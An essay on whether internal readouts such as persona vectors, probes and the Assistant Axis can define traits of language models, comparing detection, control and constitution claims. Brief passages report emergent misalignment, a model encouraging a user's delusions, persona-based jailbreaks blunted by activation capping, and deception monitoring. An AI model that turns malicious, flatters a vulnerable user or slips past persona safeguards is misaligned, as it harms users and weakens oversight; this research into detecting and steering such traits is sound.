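# Can a single internal readout define a property of a language model?

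## Readouts, judged behaviour and three claims that are easily confused

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and predicts how it continues. Interpretability researchers study the long lists of numbers the network computes as it runs to learn how it produces its output. One common method reduces these numbers to a single score. A researcher picks a property, such as being "evil", refusing a request or recognising a test, finds a pattern of internal activity that goes with it, and measures how strongly the pattern is present. Researchers often use the score to support a claim about the model as a whole, such as that it has become more evil or that it is aware of being tested. Whether the score can support such a claim depends on how it relates to what the model does, and on what it means for a model to have the property.

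### From text to a single number

A model first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, an ordered list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, write the work of one layer as two additions (leaving out a rescaling step):

x_mid = x + attention(x)

x_next = x_mid + feedforward(x_mid)

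The attention block brings in information from other tokens, and the feed-forward block transforms each token's vector separately. Both blocks add their outputs to a running vector at each token position, called the residual stream, which every layer reads from. An activation, written h below, is this vector at one layer for one token. In Gemma 2-2B-it, a small Google model with 26 layers, each activation holds 2,304 numbers.

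A direction is a fixed vector v in the same space, usually scaled to length 1. The projection of h onto v is the dot product

r(h) = h·v = h₁v₁ + h₂v₂ + … + h_d v_d

The projection of an activation onto a direction v is large when the activation extends far along v, zero when the two are at right angles, and negative when the activation points the other way. A readout is any fixed rule that turns activations into a score for a property, and the projection is the simplest one. To compare two directions, researchers compute the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle, and −1 for opposite directions. In a space of 2,304 dimensions, two unrelated directions typically have a cosine of only about 0.02 in size, so a near-right angle is expected by chance.

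The usual justification for letting one direction stand for a concept is the linear representation hypothesis. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) separates a weak form, that networks encode some features approximately as directions, from a strong form, that they encode all or nearly all features this way. The weak form leaves open whether any particular property is encoded as a direction. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) warns that studies often assume the hypothesis when they choose a linear method. Without testing a non-linear alternative, researchers cannot rule out that it would have worked better.

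There are two standard recipes for finding v. The difference of means subtracts one average activation from another:

v = mean(h on texts with the property) − mean(h on contrasting texts)

Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting the Gradient*, computed an "evil" direction for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model. They prompted a language model to answer questions in an evil persona and again in an opposite one, and kept the answers that a second model judged to fit the persona. They then ran Qwen on both sets, averaged its activations over the answer tokens in each, and took the difference between the two averages. Researchers call a direction made this way for a character trait a persona vector.

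The other method is a probe, a simple classifier that a researcher fits to activations with known labels. A linear probe computes w·h + c and classifies the property as present when the result is above zero, so its weights w are also a direction. Belinkov (2021) stresses in *Probing Classifiers* that a probe's accuracy depends on the probe and its dataset as well as on the model. A flexible probe can memorise its training examples. To check for this, researchers also fit the probe to random labels and subtract its accuracy on those from its accuracy on the real labels.

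### Changing the activations and scoring the result

Readouts only observe. Steering intervenes, by adding a multiple of a direction to the activations while the model runs:

h′ = h + αv

where α sets the strength. Ablation removes whatever part of the activation lies along the direction:

h′ = h − (h·v)v

With a third operation, patching or interchange intervention, a researcher takes a value from one run and puts it into another. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, write it for a single direction as

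h_B′ = h_B + (p_A − p_B)v

where p_A and p_B are the projections on inputs A and B. The model processes B, but with the projection it had on A, and the rest of the activation stays as it was. Setting p_A to zero turns the formula into ablation.

To measure how an intervention or a round of training affected a trait like "evil", researchers mostly ask another model to judge the answers. Grant and colleagues gave their model 20 open-ended questions that invite the trait and collected ten answers to each. GPT-4.1-mini scored each answer from 0 to 100 using a rubric, and the researchers averaged the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge gave to each. A separate rubric scored whether the answers were coherent. When the researchers used Llama-3.3-70B as the judge instead, the order of their results held, but the absolute scores changed. A score of 33 is therefore meaningful only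 in comparison with other scores from the same judge on the same questions.

### Detecting, controlling and constituting

Suppose a researcher has a readout r(h) = h·v for some property. Three different claims can now be made for it:

- It detects the property: r(h) is reliably higher in states that have the property than in states that lack it.
- It controls the behaviour: pushing the activations along v makes the behaviour appear or disappear.
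- It constitutes the property: a high r(h) is what having the property consists in, so that a model with a high value has the property whatever it does, and a model with a low value lacks it.

Detection claims are about correlation, control claims are about cause and effect, and constitution claims are about what the property is. Papers rarely argue for constitution claims openly, but tend to make them implicitly by restating a sentence like "the projection on the evil vector rose" as "the model became more evil".

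A toy network from Makelov and colleagues shows the difference between the three claims. The network takes a number x, computes three hidden values (h₁, h₂, h₃) = (x, 0, x), and outputs 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃, which equals x. Suppose the property is "outputs a large number". The value h₁ detects this property perfectly because it is a copy of x, but changing it doesn't affect the output because its output weight is zero. Raising h₂ by 1 raises the output by 2, so h₂ controls the output, but it is zero on every input and therefore detects nothing. Outputting a large number can't consist in either value, because the network still outputs large numbers when h₁ is erased and normally outputs them with h₂ at zero.

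Passing both tests is not enough either, because more than one direction can pass them. The value h₃ detects and controls, but so does the direction halfway between h₁ and h₂, (1, 1, 0)/√2. The projection onto this direction is proportional to x, so it detects x. Patching along it from an input x′ into an input x gives the hidden values ((x + x′)/2, (x′ − x)/2, x), and the output is then 2·(x′ − x)/2 + x = x′, exactly as if the network had received x′. This direction is at right angles to h₃, and since both pass, the tests cannot determine which of them the property consists in. Makelov and colleagues regard the mixed direction as an illusion, because the signal normally travels through h₃. They concede that the distinction is artificial in a network this small, since rotating the coordinates makes the two directions swap roles. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et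 al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that intuitive and desirable explanations can also count as illusions under Makelov and colleagues' definition. Both directions pass both tests whether or not the mixed one is called an illusion.

In real models, too, a direction that detects a property can fail to control it. Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, asked Gemma 2-2B-it about invented things ("What is the capital of Norlandia?") and real ones. From layer 5 on, a linear probe separated the two groups without error. A difference-of-means direction separated them just as well, but steering along it reduced refusals and so increased fabrication. Steering along a second detecting direction, built from the output weights of cautious opening words such as "Unfortunately", cut fabrication only from about 70% to about 40%. The two detecting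 directions had a cosine of 0.11 with each other, and cosines of −0.06 and 0.12 with the direction that produces refusals. For output format, however, a single direction both separated plain JSON answers from answers wrapped in code fences and, when added, removed the fences every time.

The cosines deserve less weight here than the steering results. Galeone and colleagues found that for output format, too, a direction built from activations was nearly at right angles to the one that steered the model successfully, and they conclude that the angle does not predict whether a behaviour can be steered. The same caution applies to *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (2026), where probes that detect which values a text emphasises had average cosines of 0.025 to 0.037 with the directions that change that emphasis, which is about the chance level. This does show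 that a probe can detect a property well without resembling the direction that changes it.

How models store information may be one reason the best direction for predicting a concept can differ from the best direction for steering with it. Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, call this mismatch a "predict/control discrepancy" and give a hypothetical example in which a layer adds to each token's vector a transformed copy of the previous token's vector. If v marks toxic content in the current token, then Av, where A is the transformation, marks it in the previous one. A probe fitted across many tokens might yield v + Av. But the current token may affect what comes next more than the previous one does, in which case the best steering vector would weight v and Av unequally. They describe the analysis as speculative, though plausible given how attention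 works.

Belinkov asks whether the model uses the information that a probe finds. One test, which *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) credits to Elazar and colleagues, is to remove the probe's direction and measure how much the model's performance changes. Detection without control can still be useful. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), Sharkey, Batson and colleagues note that it may be hard to tell features that only recognise deception, for instance in a story about a liar, from mechanisms that cause it. They add that a monitor that flags both could still help to catch the mechanisms that cause deception. An alarm from such a monitor is worth checking, but it does not establish that the model is deceptive.

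### When different states produce the same behaviour

Write b(h) for the judged behaviour that a state h leads to. This is an idealisation, since a judge scores whole answers, which depend on many activations and on random sampling. Now suppose there are two states h and h′ with

b(h) = b(h′) but r(h) ≠ r(h′)

Different states can then have the same behaviour score b but different readouts r. No rule can recover r from b, because it would have to return two different numbers for the same input. A threshold on r between r(h) and r(h′) puts two states with the same behaviour into different classes, so it must misclassify one of them.

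A threshold can still work despite this. If all states with the behaviour have readings above 3 and all others have readings below 3, a threshold of 3 correctly classifies both a reading of 5 and a reading of 9. A threshold of this kind fails when some state with the behaviour has a reading no higher than that of some state without it.

For example, a model's internal state might be just two numbers, (a, b), where b now means the second number. The behaviour occurs when a + b is at least 2, and the readout is a.

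| State (a, b) | a + b | Behaviour occurs | Readout a |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 2 | yes | 2 |
| (1, 1) | 2 | yes | 1 |
| (0, 2) | 2 | yes | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | no | 1 |
| (0, 0) | 0 | no | 0 |

If the test set contains only states like (2, 0) as examples of the behaviour, and (1, 0) and (0, 0) as examples without it, a threshold of 1.5 on a gives a perfect score. Adding 2 to a in the state (0, 0) also produces the behaviour, and ablating a in the state (2, 0) removes it, so the readout looks excellent by the usual standards. But it misses (1, 1) and (0, 2), which also show the behaviour, if they are added to the test set. Lowering the threshold to 1 catches (1, 1) but also flags (1, 0), which has the same value of a but doesn't show the behaviour. Lowering it to 0 flags every state.

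The choice of examples also affects the direction. The difference of means between (2, 0) and (0, 0) points along a. If the examples of the behaviour are an even mix of all three kinds, their average is (1, 1), and projecting onto that direction sorts all five states correctly. Better data is therefore sometimes enough to fix the problem. It isn't enough if the rule changes so that the behaviour occurs only when either number reaches 2 on its own. Then (2, 0) and (0, 2) show the behaviour and (1, 1) does not, but (1, 1) lies exactly halfway between them, so every projection gives it the average of their two readings. It therefore passes any threshold that both of them pass, and no single direction can separate it from them.

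### Three places where this can happen

One model can be in either state, depending on the input. Gemma 2-2B-it made up answers to about 70% of the questions about invented things that Galeone and colleagues used in their steering experiment, even though its activations distinguish invented things from real ones. A judge who records only whether the model answers gives fabricated and true answers the same score, while the probe scores them differently. Testing a wider range of inputs can reveal such cases.

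Different interventions on one model can also produce similar behaviour. In *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) steered the sentiment of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with two vectors that pointed in partly opposite directions (cosine −0.54). The resulting sentiment scores differed by 0.19 standard deviations, which they consider negligible. However, steering can push activations to values that no ordinary input produces, so this similarity does not show that the model reaches both states without steering.

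The states can also belong to models with different training. Grant and colleagues fine-tuned copies of Qwen on "evil" answers with two protective methods. One adds the persona vector to the activations during training, and the other adds a prompt that elicits the trait. Both additions are removed for testing. The judge gave the two resulting models similar scores, 33.3 and 31.6, compared with 91.7 for a model without protection. Yet relative to the original model, the average projection on the evil direction had moved by −7.0 in the first and by +2.2 in the second. Interpreting this as a difference in evilness assumes that the direction still means the same thing after training. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) treats the hypothesis as a family of claims that differ in which representations they count as the same. Anyone who compares two models has to choose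 which representations to count as the same.

### What "identifiable" means

Statisticians call a parameter identifiable when no two of its values imply the same distribution of observations. In the two-number model, someone who sees only the sum a + b cannot identify a, because (2, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 2) all give 2. Repeated observations can reduce error from ordinary noise, but seeing the sum again does not help identify a. Measuring b as well makes a identifiable.

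Identifiability therefore always depends on the evidence allowed. Venkatesh and Kurapath distinguish an observer who has only the model's text from one who can also read and change the activations at one layer. They call a steering vector identifiable if no other vector, apart from rescaled copies, produces the same outputs across all prompts and steering strengths. An observer with access to the activations can easily compute r(h) once someone has chosen v, but may still be unable to tell which v, if any, should be identified with the property.

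Whether a single readout can define a property depends on what it means for a model to have that property, and there are four views. On the direction view, a model is evil, refusing or aware of a test when its activations extend far enough along a certain direction. On the behavioural view, a model has the property when it acts, or would act, accordingly, whatever internal states produce the action. On the causal-role view, a model has the property when some internal state plays the right part in linking the model's inputs to its other states and its outputs. On the construct view, no single measure defines the property, and readouts, judged behaviour and interventions are all imperfect evidence of it.

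## The view that a direction in activation space is the property

For a trait such as "evil", the direction view amounts to a definition in terms of the projection h·v:

the model is evil at this moment ⇔ h·v > t

To apply the definition, a researcher has to choose a layer, the tokens over which to average h, a recipe for v and a threshold t. A graded version drops the threshold and lets the projection measure how evil the model is. The argument for the view has four steps:

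1. The direction separates cases: projections are higher when the model shows the trait than when it doesn't.
2. Moving the activations along the direction changes the behaviour.
3. The projection predicts behaviour in new cases.
4. Therefore, having the trait is having a high projection.

Steps 1 and 3 are detection claims and step 2 is a control claim, so experiments can test all three. Step 4, the disputed step, is a constitution claim. The best case for it has to draw on papers that were written to establish the other three.

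### What the linear representation hypothesis supplies

The idea that networks store concepts as directions goes back to word vectors. In 2013 researchers noticed that the vector for "king" minus the vector for "queen" roughly equals "man" minus "woman", as if one direction stood for gender. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* traces the modern wording of the hypothesis to Elhage and colleagues (2022). Park and colleagues (2024) later split it into three claims about a concept such as male versus female: the differences between all matching pairs of words lie in one subspace, a linear probe can measure the concept, and adding a steering vector can change it. They showed that a suitable way of measuring angles unifies the three claims, but their theory covers only a model's last layer, and persona vectors usually come from middle layers.

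The second part is a detection claim and the third is a control claim, but none of the three is a constitution claim. A network summarising a novel about a murderer could represent cruelty along a direction without being cruel itself.

The result of a search for a direction also depends on how the researcher defines the concept. The survey describes a network trained on the board game Othello, in which linear probes told black pieces from white ones only 62–75% of the time. When the probes instead classified pieces as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, accuracy reached 99%. Some concepts have no single direction. Models arrange the days of the week in a circle, for example. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* calls the strong form of the hypothesis "almost certainly false", but accepts a weak form, in which some features grow steadily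 along a direction over a useful range. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) distinguishes storing features as directions from recovering them with a linear readout, and finds a gap between what linear and non-linear decoders can achieve. The direction view requires only the weak form, but that form must hold for every trait the view covers, and a projection must read each trait well.

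### How to make a persona vector

In *Persona Vectors*, Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025) automated the difference-of-means method so that it starts from a trait's name and a short description.

1. **Contrasting prompts.** A language model writes five pairs of system prompts, which are standing instructions placed before a conversation. One prompt in each pair asks for the trait and the other asks for its opposite. The language model also writes a scoring rubric and 40 questions that might bring the trait out. Half the questions are for building the vector and half for testing it.
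2. **Answers.** The model under study answers the first 20 questions under both kinds of prompt, ten times each.
3. **Filtering.** A judge model scores every answer for the trait from 0 to 100. The researchers discard answers that don't match their prompt, such as a harmless answer to an "evil" prompt.
4. **Averaging and subtraction.** At every layer, they take the difference of means between the two sets of remaining answers.
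5. **Choice of layer.** They steer with the vector from each layer in turn and keep the one that changes the judged trait most.

To monitor a model, Chen and colleagues project the activation at the last token of the prompt onto the vector, before the model has written anything. Across prompts that ranged from discouraging a trait to encouraging it, this projection correlated with the judge's score for the answer at r = 0.75 to 0.83, depending on the trait. Most of that correlation came from differences between types of prompt, and it was more modest among prompts of the same type. They also fine-tuned models on various datasets, and how far each model moved along the vector correlated with its trait score afterwards at r = 0.76 to 0.97. Steering along the vector raised the trait, and steering against it lowered it. They claim only detection and control, in line with the paper's subtitle,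 "Monitoring and Controlling Character Traits in Language Models".

The directions seem to begin forming early in training. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) adapts the procedure to published training snapshots of OLMo-3-7B, an open model. Working vectors could be extracted after only 0.22% of pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict text. Vectors from early snapshots still steered the finished chat model, even though the earliest had a cosine of only about 0.3 with their final counterparts. This supports the direction view but also complicates it, because two fairly different vectors could each be the trait. The paper avoids the problem by defining a persona as a behavioural disposition scored with a rubric. The claim is then, once again, that the vector can be used to detect and control the disposition.

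Other researchers have checked the vectors against graded scales. For detection, *Neural Transparency* (2025) reports a roughly linear relation between persona-vector scores and the strength of the trait instruction in the system prompt, graded from 1 to 5, although the relation was notably weak for hallucination. For control, *PERSONA* (2026) reports that scores on a 44-item personality questionnaire rose or fell in proportion to steering strength for every vector tested except "dependable".

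### The Assistant Axis

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, applied the same method to whole characters. They had three open models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and answer 240 questions in each role under five system prompts. After a judge model removed out-of-character answers, they averaged the activations for each role into a role vector.

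They then used principal component analysis to find the directions, or components, along which the role vectors differ most. Between 4 and 19 components, depending on the model, account for 70% of the variance among roles, in a space of thousands of dimensions. The first component runs from bards and ghosts to reviewers and consultants, and the models' ordinary answers lie close to the reviewers and consultants. The Assistant Axis is the average activation for ordinary answers minus the average of the role vectors. At the middle layer, its cosine with the first component is above 0.71 in all three models. On ordinary chats, the components that describe roles account for only 19% to 34% of the variance in activations. The rest probably reflects the content and grammar of the answers.

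Steering away from the assistant end made the models more likely to fully adopt a role. When Qwen was told to play an economist and asked where it came from, it normally answered that Alibaba had developed it, but with steering it claimed to have been born in São Paulo.

To hold a model near its usual position, Lu and colleagues used what they call activation capping:

h′ = h − v·min(h·v − τ, 0)

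If the projection is at or above the limit τ, the minimum is zero and nothing changes. If τ is 5 and the projection is 3, the minimum is −2, so the formula adds 2v and brings the projection up to 5. The researchers set τ at about the average for ordinary answers and capped 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. With the best settings from their search, capping reduced harmful answers to prompts that use a persona to get around safety training by nearly 60%, without lowering overall scores on four tests of ability. In one simulated conversation, Qwen encouraged a user who was losing touch with reality and called the user "a pioneer of the new kind of mind". With capping, it hedged and steered the user towards healthier behaviour.

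Capping is better evidence for step 2 than ordinary steering, because it changes the projection only when it falls below a typical value, and raises it no further than that value. The evidence for step 3 is weaker. The projection during a first exchange correlated at only 0.39 to 0.52 with the rate of harmful answers in the next exchange. The angel and demon roles lie about equally far from the assistant, yet the demon role led to more harmful answers. The axis therefore measures distance from the usual character better than it measures harmfulness. Lu and colleagues claim that the axis can be used for detection and control, but they call the assumption that the assistant persona corresponds to a linear direction "likely flawed".

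### Traits that steering did not raise

Most of this work covers a few traits that researchers expected the method to work on. In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026) ran the persona-vector procedure on 53 traits in two open models, Qwen3-8B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. They called a trait natural if the model scored at least 70 out of 100 for it before steering and steering added no more than 10 points. A trait was steerable if its score started below 70 and steering added at least 10 points. It was intractable if its score started low and steering barely changed it, or if the procedure produced no usable vector.

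| Domain | Traits | Qwen3-8B: steerable / natural / intractable | gpt-oss-20b: steerable / natural / intractable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapist behaviour | 17 | 10 / 6 / 1 | 10 / 6 / 1 |
| General style and personality | 19 | 16 / 3 / 0 | 7 / 7 / 4 (no vector for "evil") |
| Teaching young children | 8 | 2 / 6 / 0 | 1 / 7 / 0 |
| Carrying out tasks as an agent | 9 | 0 / 9 / 0 | 0 / 9 / 0 |

Natural traits do not count against the direction view, since a model that is already patient has little room to become more so. But lack of room cannot explain why steering lowered some scores. In gpt-oss-20b, steering towards "humorous" lowered the judged humour by an average of 27.4 points, and steering towards emotional containment and empathy lowered those traits by 15.4 and 8.4. One possible cause is general damage to the answers, because Zeng and colleagues averaged over several layers at their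 highest steering strength. They ran no comparison with random vectors, which would have helped to distinguish damage from a vector that points the wrong way. They describe their claims as behavioural rather than mechanistic, so their claim is that the vectors control behaviour, and it has exceptions.

They also added two vectors at once, for all 171 pairs of general traits in Qwen3-8B. If each direction were its trait, adding both should normally give a model with both traits. But in 40 pairs, each trait scored more than 20 points lower than when its vector was added alone. This conflicts with a theorem in *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models* (Ma, Zhang and Weng, 2026). The theorem assumes that trait scores respond almost linearly to small changes in activations, and it concludes that two traits can always be combined by adding enough of the second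 vector, if their vectors do not point in opposing directions. The 40 failed pairs had an average cosine of 0.24, higher than the 0.13 of the pairs that combined well. The steering was strong, so the linearity assumption may hold only for smaller changes.

Whether steering works also depends on which behaviour researchers measure. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, built directions for risk-taking in nine ways and tested them in four open models. They measured the models' play in two gambling games, turning over cards and inflating a balloon, and their self-reports in two questionnaires. Five of the nine methods start from descriptions of personality, and one of those follows the persona-vector recipe. These five clearly affected the questionnaires, compared with random directions, in 31 of 40 combinations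 of method, model and questionnaire, but clearly affected the games in none of 40. Directions built from the model's own choices in a game changed play in all 16 combinations but hardly affected the questionnaires, and they kept only 7% of their effect when applied to the other game.

A steered model can describe itself as a risk-taker and still play games cautiously. Anyone who identifies risk-taking with a single direction would have to choose between one that controls self-description and others that each control behavior in one game. Kocielnik and colleagues make separate control claims for each kind of output, and their results are evidence against the claim that a single direction constitutes risk-taking. The models were small and the study covered one trait, but few other studies have tested persona vectors on choices with stakes.

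### The disputed step

Even if the first three steps hold for some trait, step 4 needs a further premise, that whatever detects, controls and predicts a trait is that trait. This is false as a general rule, because in the toy network described earlier, two directions at right angles both detected and controlled the output. A defender has a stronger case if they present the identity as the best explanation of the evidence. Chemists identified water with H₂O because the identity explained so much about how water behaves, and a direction might be identified with a trait for the same reason.

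Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, come closest to providing such an explanation. They start from emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it malicious in general. In one case, researchers trained a model to answer a coding question with a command that deletes every file in a folder, and it then named Hitler as a dinner guest. Training on file deletion is unlikely to have taught the model that answer. Beckmann and Butlin suggest that the routes to both answers already existed, and that training moved the model along a "gateway" direction that opens many such routes at once. If they are right, the model's varied evil answers share this direction, which explains why they appear together. But the direction could still be a cause of the trait rather than the trait itself.

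Beckmann and Butlin define personas as stable profiles of dispositions, which fits the behavioural view better. But they also consider a constitution claim about minds, according to which a conversation contains a new mind whenever the activations enter a different region of persona space. They treat this as one of three serious candidates and don't settle on it.

A small experiment by Beckmann and Butlin is evidence against simply equating a trait with a direction. Using Qwen 3 32B and a conversation in which the model gradually comes to claim consciousness, they capped the projection onto the Assistant Axis only while the model was writing. The projections during the user's turns hardly changed. Beckmann and Butlin infer that on those tokens the axis represents the user instead of the model's own character. The result is preliminary, but if it holds, the same projection represents different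 things depending on whether the model is writing the text or reading it. A defender of the view can restrict the definition to tokens the model writes, but then the trait depends on what the model is using the projection for as well as on the projection itself.

The nearest thing to a constitution claim in this literature is the scoring method of Ma and colleagues. They object that questionnaires mix up a model's performance with its "intrinsic dispositions", and propose to read personality from activations. Let p be the vector from the average activation under a trait-avoiding prompt to the average under a trait-promoting one, and n the vector from the same starting point to the average under a neutral prompt. Then

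c = (n·p)/(p·p)

score = s_avoid + c·(s_promote − s_avoid)

where s_avoid and s_promote are a judge's average scores for the answers under the two trait prompts. If the judge gives 10 and 90, and the neutral activation lies a quarter of the way along p, the model scores 10 + 0.25 × 80 = 30. No judge looks at the neutral answers. The position along the direction determines where the model falls between the two end points, whatever it actually wrote. Ma and colleagues found these scores more stable under rewording than questionnaire scores, but a stable score can still be a stable measure of the wrong thing.

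### Is the argument circular?

The end points in that formula are judge scores, which raises a general objection. The persona-vector procedure relies on a judge to choose which answers go into the averages, choose the layer and determine whether steering has worked. The "evil" direction is therefore whatever separates answers judged evil from the rest, so it seems odd to claim that evil consists in this direction and that judged behaviour is only a symptom of it. Moskvoretskii and colleagues report that filtering is necessary to get a meaningful direction at all, and Zeng and colleagues got no "evil" vector from gpt-oss-20b because the model refused to write the evil answers they needed.

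The reply is that a measure can be reliable beyond the examples used to build it. People first checked thermometers against what felt hot and cold, and now trust a thermometer over their own skin. A persona vector could earn similar trust if it worked well beyond the answers that the judge selected. Zeng and colleagues, for example, extracted an "evil" vector from a version of gpt-oss-20b that someone else had fine-tuned to behave without scruples, and added it to the original model. The original's average evil score reached 61.6, though with wide variation between answers. The vector therefore worked in a model whose answers had not been used to extract it, although gpt-oss-20b itself scored the results.

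Zhang, Wang and Su (2026), in *From Representations to Behaviors*, tried to rule out another form of the problem, that a direction only picks up the wording of the contrasting prompts. For each of five personality traits, they wrote 500 pairs of contrasting reactions to the same situation. They then looked for features using a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to express activations as a combination of a few features from a large set. Their conscientiousness feature was active in 347 of the conscientious reactions and 31 of the others. After they rephrased all the texts, the counts were 349 and 20. For neuroticism, the difference between the two counts fell from 274 to 151, so wording accounted for part of that signal. Steering with the chosen features also shifted the model's choices in a separate set of situations and changed its performance on social tasks. They claim that the features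 can be used to detect and control the traits. A judge helped choose the features, but the later tests went well beyond the examples it had seen.

The reply is therefore sound in principle, and evidence has begun to support it for some vectors. The most important test of a vector is one that doesn't depend on a judge's opinion of the trait. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) describes one such design, which records the judge's rating and the projection alongside the model's decisions, such as how much money it shares. Its claims are again about detection and control. Kocielnik and colleagues also ran a test of this kind, using gambling games, and found that the direction built with the persona-vector recipe changed what the models reported about themselves but not how they played.

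## The view that behaviour defines the property

If steering makes a model describe itself as a risk-taker but doesn't change how it gambles, it is natural to say that the model has not become a risk-taker. The behavioural view explains why. On this view, a model takes risks, refuses or is evil if it acts that way, or would in the right circumstances, and its internal states matter only because they produce the behaviour. For "evil", the definition is

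the model is evil ⇔ in enough situations of the relevant kind, it gives or would give evil answers

To apply this definition, a researcher has to choose the situations, a judge, and how often the behaviour must occur. The words "or would give" make the definition a claim about dispositions, meaning what the model tends to do under given conditions, even if those conditions never arise.

### Behavioural and mechanistic definitions

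A property can be defined by what a thing observably does (a behavioural definition) or by how it does it (a mechanistic definition). Researchers have defined induction heads both ways. An attention block contains several heads, each of which moves information between tokens differently. An induction head helps a model continue a repeated pattern. If token B followed token A earlier in the text and A appears again, the head makes the model more likely to predict B.

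Elhage and colleagues described a mechanism for induction heads in 2021. A head in an earlier layer adds information to each token's vector about which token came before it. When the current token is A, the induction head attends to a position whose previous token was A, finds B there, and copies B as the prediction for the next token. A year later, Olsson and colleagues used a behavioural test instead. They gave models repeated random sequences and counted a head as an induction head if it attended back to the matching place in the earlier copy and raised the score of the token that came next there. A head can pass this test regardless of how it finds the matching place.

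Heads that pass the behavioural test often do other things too, even in very small models. In one four-layer model that completes Python documentation, a single head works both as an induction head and as a rough "previous token" head. We therefore can't reliably predict what removing a head will do just from knowing that it passed the test, but knowing its mechanism helps.

Behavioural definitions are safer when nobody understands the mechanism yet. People could recognise fire even when the leading theory held that burning things release a substance called phlogiston. If they had defined fire as escaping phlogiston, they would have had to conclude that fire didn't exist once that theory was disproved. Defining "evil" as a direction carries a similar risk, because the theory that models store traits as directions may be wrong for that trait.

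### Why behaviour might come first

The case for a behavioural definition starts with why people care about these properties. Whether an AI system has seized power doesn't depend on the mechanism that led to it, and a harmful answer is just as harmful when the projection on the evil direction is low. Behaviour is also easier to check, because anyone can read a model's answers, while reading its activations requires access to the network and a sound theory of what they represent.

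Much of the evidence for readouts also comes from behaviour, such as the judged answers that support persona vectors. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) points out that researchers often infer what a component does by ablating, patching or steering it and observing how the model's behaviour changes.

Friedman and Duede (2026) argue in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* that probes are too coarse to distinguish some mental states. Their main example is the difference between believing a claim and accepting it. Someone who accepts a claim acts on it for some purpose without necessarily thinking it true, as a defence lawyer might accept that a client is innocent. Both states affect what a system does, apply to many topics and have to be fairly consistent, so a probe that separates true statements from false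 ones could be detecting either. To distinguish them, a researcher has to vary the situation. Belief should change with the evidence but not with the practical stakes alone, whereas acceptance depends on the stakes. For a language model, Friedman and Duede suggest varying the training or standing instructions, the prompt, the available tools and the earlier conversation.

They use an example from neuroscience to show how behaviour can guide the search for mechanisms. Weakly electric fish sense objects through the electric fields they produce, and adjust those fields when another fish comes near. Researchers had studied this response by applying signals across the whole body. They realised only after watching fish catch prey that such broad signals are mostly communication, and that prey produce narrow ones. When they applied narrow signals, they found a filtering mechanism they would otherwise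 have missed.

This is a good argument for studying behaviour early and widely, but it doesn't establish that behaviour defines the property. Friedman and Duede largely set aside the question of whether models have mental states. Williams and colleagues call the contrast between behavioural and mechanistic approaches misleading, and note that many different algorithms can produce the same outputs from the same inputs. The claim that the property consists in behaviour, or in the disposition to it, needs a separate argument, and philosophers have developed one for belief.

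### Belief as a pattern of dispositions

In *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*, Schwitzgebel (2000) treats believing something as matching a "dispositional stereotype", a cluster of tendencies that people associate with the belief. Someone who believes that there is beer in the fridge tends to say so when asked, to look there when wanting a beer, to feel surprised if it is missing, and to infer that the fridge isn't empty. No single tendency is necessary or sufficient. Some failures to act as the stereotype predicts don't count against the belief, as when a stingy host knows about the beer but keeps quiet.

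The dispositional account allows for cases between believing and not believing. Schwitzgebel describes a mother who sincerely tells a friend that her son doesn't smoke marijuana, but is suspicious when he comes home late with bloodshot eyes. Once someone has described all her tendencies, he writes, "There are no further facts to report." A model that calls itself a risk-taker but gambles cautiously would be a similar case, and a dispositionalist can describe both tendencies without having to decide whether the model is a risk-taker.

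Schwitzgebel's later paper, *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"*, makes the constitution claim explicit. On this view, having a belief consists entirely in "surface" facts, which include dispositions but exclude brain states and low-level architecture. It isn't enough for the belief to vary with those facts. Schwitzgebel models this on personality traits. Extraverts have brains that make them outgoing, but being an extravert consists in a pattern of acting and reacting, so anything with exactly the same pattern would be equally extraverted. If that is right for extraversion, it is plausible for sycophancy too.

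His surface is wider than behaviour, however, because it includes conscious experience. For machines that may not be conscious, he proposes a substitute called belief*, which leaves experience out. A language model believes* a claim if it

- consistently states the claim when asked about it;
- often relies on the claim when it is relevant to something else;
- rarely denies it or professes ignorance;
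- commonly draws its obvious consequences when they matter;
- does all this stably, unless it receives new evidence.

In March 2025 he asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table. It first answered iron, then listed the elements in order and concluded that the answer was cobalt. On this test the model had no belief* about this, although models of that time did much better on common knowledge, such as the capital of France. A probe might have found the right answer in the activations, but the model would still not have had the belief*.

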